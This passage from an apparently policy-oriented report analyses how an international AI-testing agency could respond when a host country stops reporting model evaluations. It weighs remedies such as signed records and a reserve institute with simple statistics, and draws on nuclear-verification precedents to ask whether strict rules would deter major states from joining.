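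After seven days of silence, the agency opens consultations under its rules. Country A has another seven days to answer and blames a staff shortage. Sixteen days before the release, the agency publishes a notice that it cannot verify the model, stops sending country A the other institutes' results, and asks Institute B to take over. Institute B needs two days to prepare.

| Remedy | Yield by the release date if A only silences its institute | If A also blocks outside testers and agency equipment |
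|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | A clear breach, but no data | The same |
| Delivery record | 0 per cent for the last 30 days, against 92 per cent for the year | The same |
| Automatic consultation | An explanation, and a public notice 16 days ahead | The same |
| Signed records | 30 failed attempts | The same |
| Reserve institute | 28 more attempts | Nothing |
| Loss of benefits | 16 days without other institutes' results | The same |
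| Agency's own test computer | Up to 60 more attempts | The time of disconnection |

If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result at the 95 per cent confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 30 attempts, this limit is 9.5 per cent. If Institute B makes 28 more attempts on the same version and the model fails those too, the limit falls to 5.0 per cent. The full 90 attempts would have lowered it to 3.3 per cent. The reserve institute would therefore recover most of the precision lost because of the silence, if the developer gave it access.

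The more troubling possibility is that the 31st attempt succeeded. If the host stopped reporting at the first bad result, the agency would receive 30 failures and then nothing, and the signed records would not reveal an attempt that the institute never sent. If the 31st attempt did succeed, the best estimate of the success rate would be one in 31, or about 3 per cent, not zero. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

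The developer may also have trained the model further during the last month, in which case the 30 records describe an older version. Institute C could test the public version from the day of release, though probably with its safeguards on. Until then, if the host were determined to resist, the agency would have 30 old records, a breach by the host and a public warning. The warning might be the most useful of these, since other governments would have 16 days to ask the developer to wait or to prepare their own defences.

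### Whether strict duties would keep the main hosts out

An agency with strict rules for hosts is of little use if the governments that matter refuse to join it. For example, if the CTBTO had accepted only hosts with a facility agreement, it might have lost more than a third of its facilities, including those in the United States and China. Some of these governments might have signed if the CTBTO had insisted, but nobody can know how many.

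The choice between lenient and strict rules depends partly on how likely the most important country is to join under strict ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one country is responsible for 70 per cent of the leading models. Under lenient rules, every country joins and delivers 60 per cent of the records due. Under strict rules, members deliver 95 per cent, but the main country may stay out, which would leave the agency with only 28.5 per cent (0.3 × 95). Strict rules then produce more records on average only if the chance that the main country joins is above 47 per cent. The 60 per cent figure overstates the value of lenient rules, however, because the missing records would probably include the results that governments most wanted to hide.

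Iran's behaviour does not clearly show whether pressure works on a host that has already joined. Iran let inspectors take samples at two disputed sites after the IAEA's board criticized it in June 2020, but removed the cameras after the board criticized it in June 2022. On the day the board adopted another resolution in November 2025, Iran formally ended an agreement on restoring inspections that had been signed in Cairo two months earlier. But Iran had already declared that agreement void and, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the IAEA had reported that Iran had taken no steps to implement it. The resolution therefore probably affected the timing more than the outcome. The British complaint suggests that patience was no more effective than pressure.

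The remedies also differ in how much they burden an honest host. Publishing delivery dates and opening consultations automatically would be almost no burden, and signed records would require the host to give up some secrecy. An agency could insist on these three from the start, because a government would struggle to justify refusing them. Putting agency computers inside an institute is a larger demand, and holding copies of models abroad is a much larger one. These two could wait until members trusted the agency more, or until an accident made them more willing to accept intrusion.

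The United States would probably not accept even the lighter duties if China stayed out, and China might feel the same about the United States. Requiring both to sign before the agreement took effect would let either government block it, repeating the test ban's mistake on a smaller scale. A better arrangement would bind each state when it signed but let the agency withhold that state's records from any rival that had not yet started reporting. The first government to sign would then give its rival nothing until the rival joined and gained access by reporting too.
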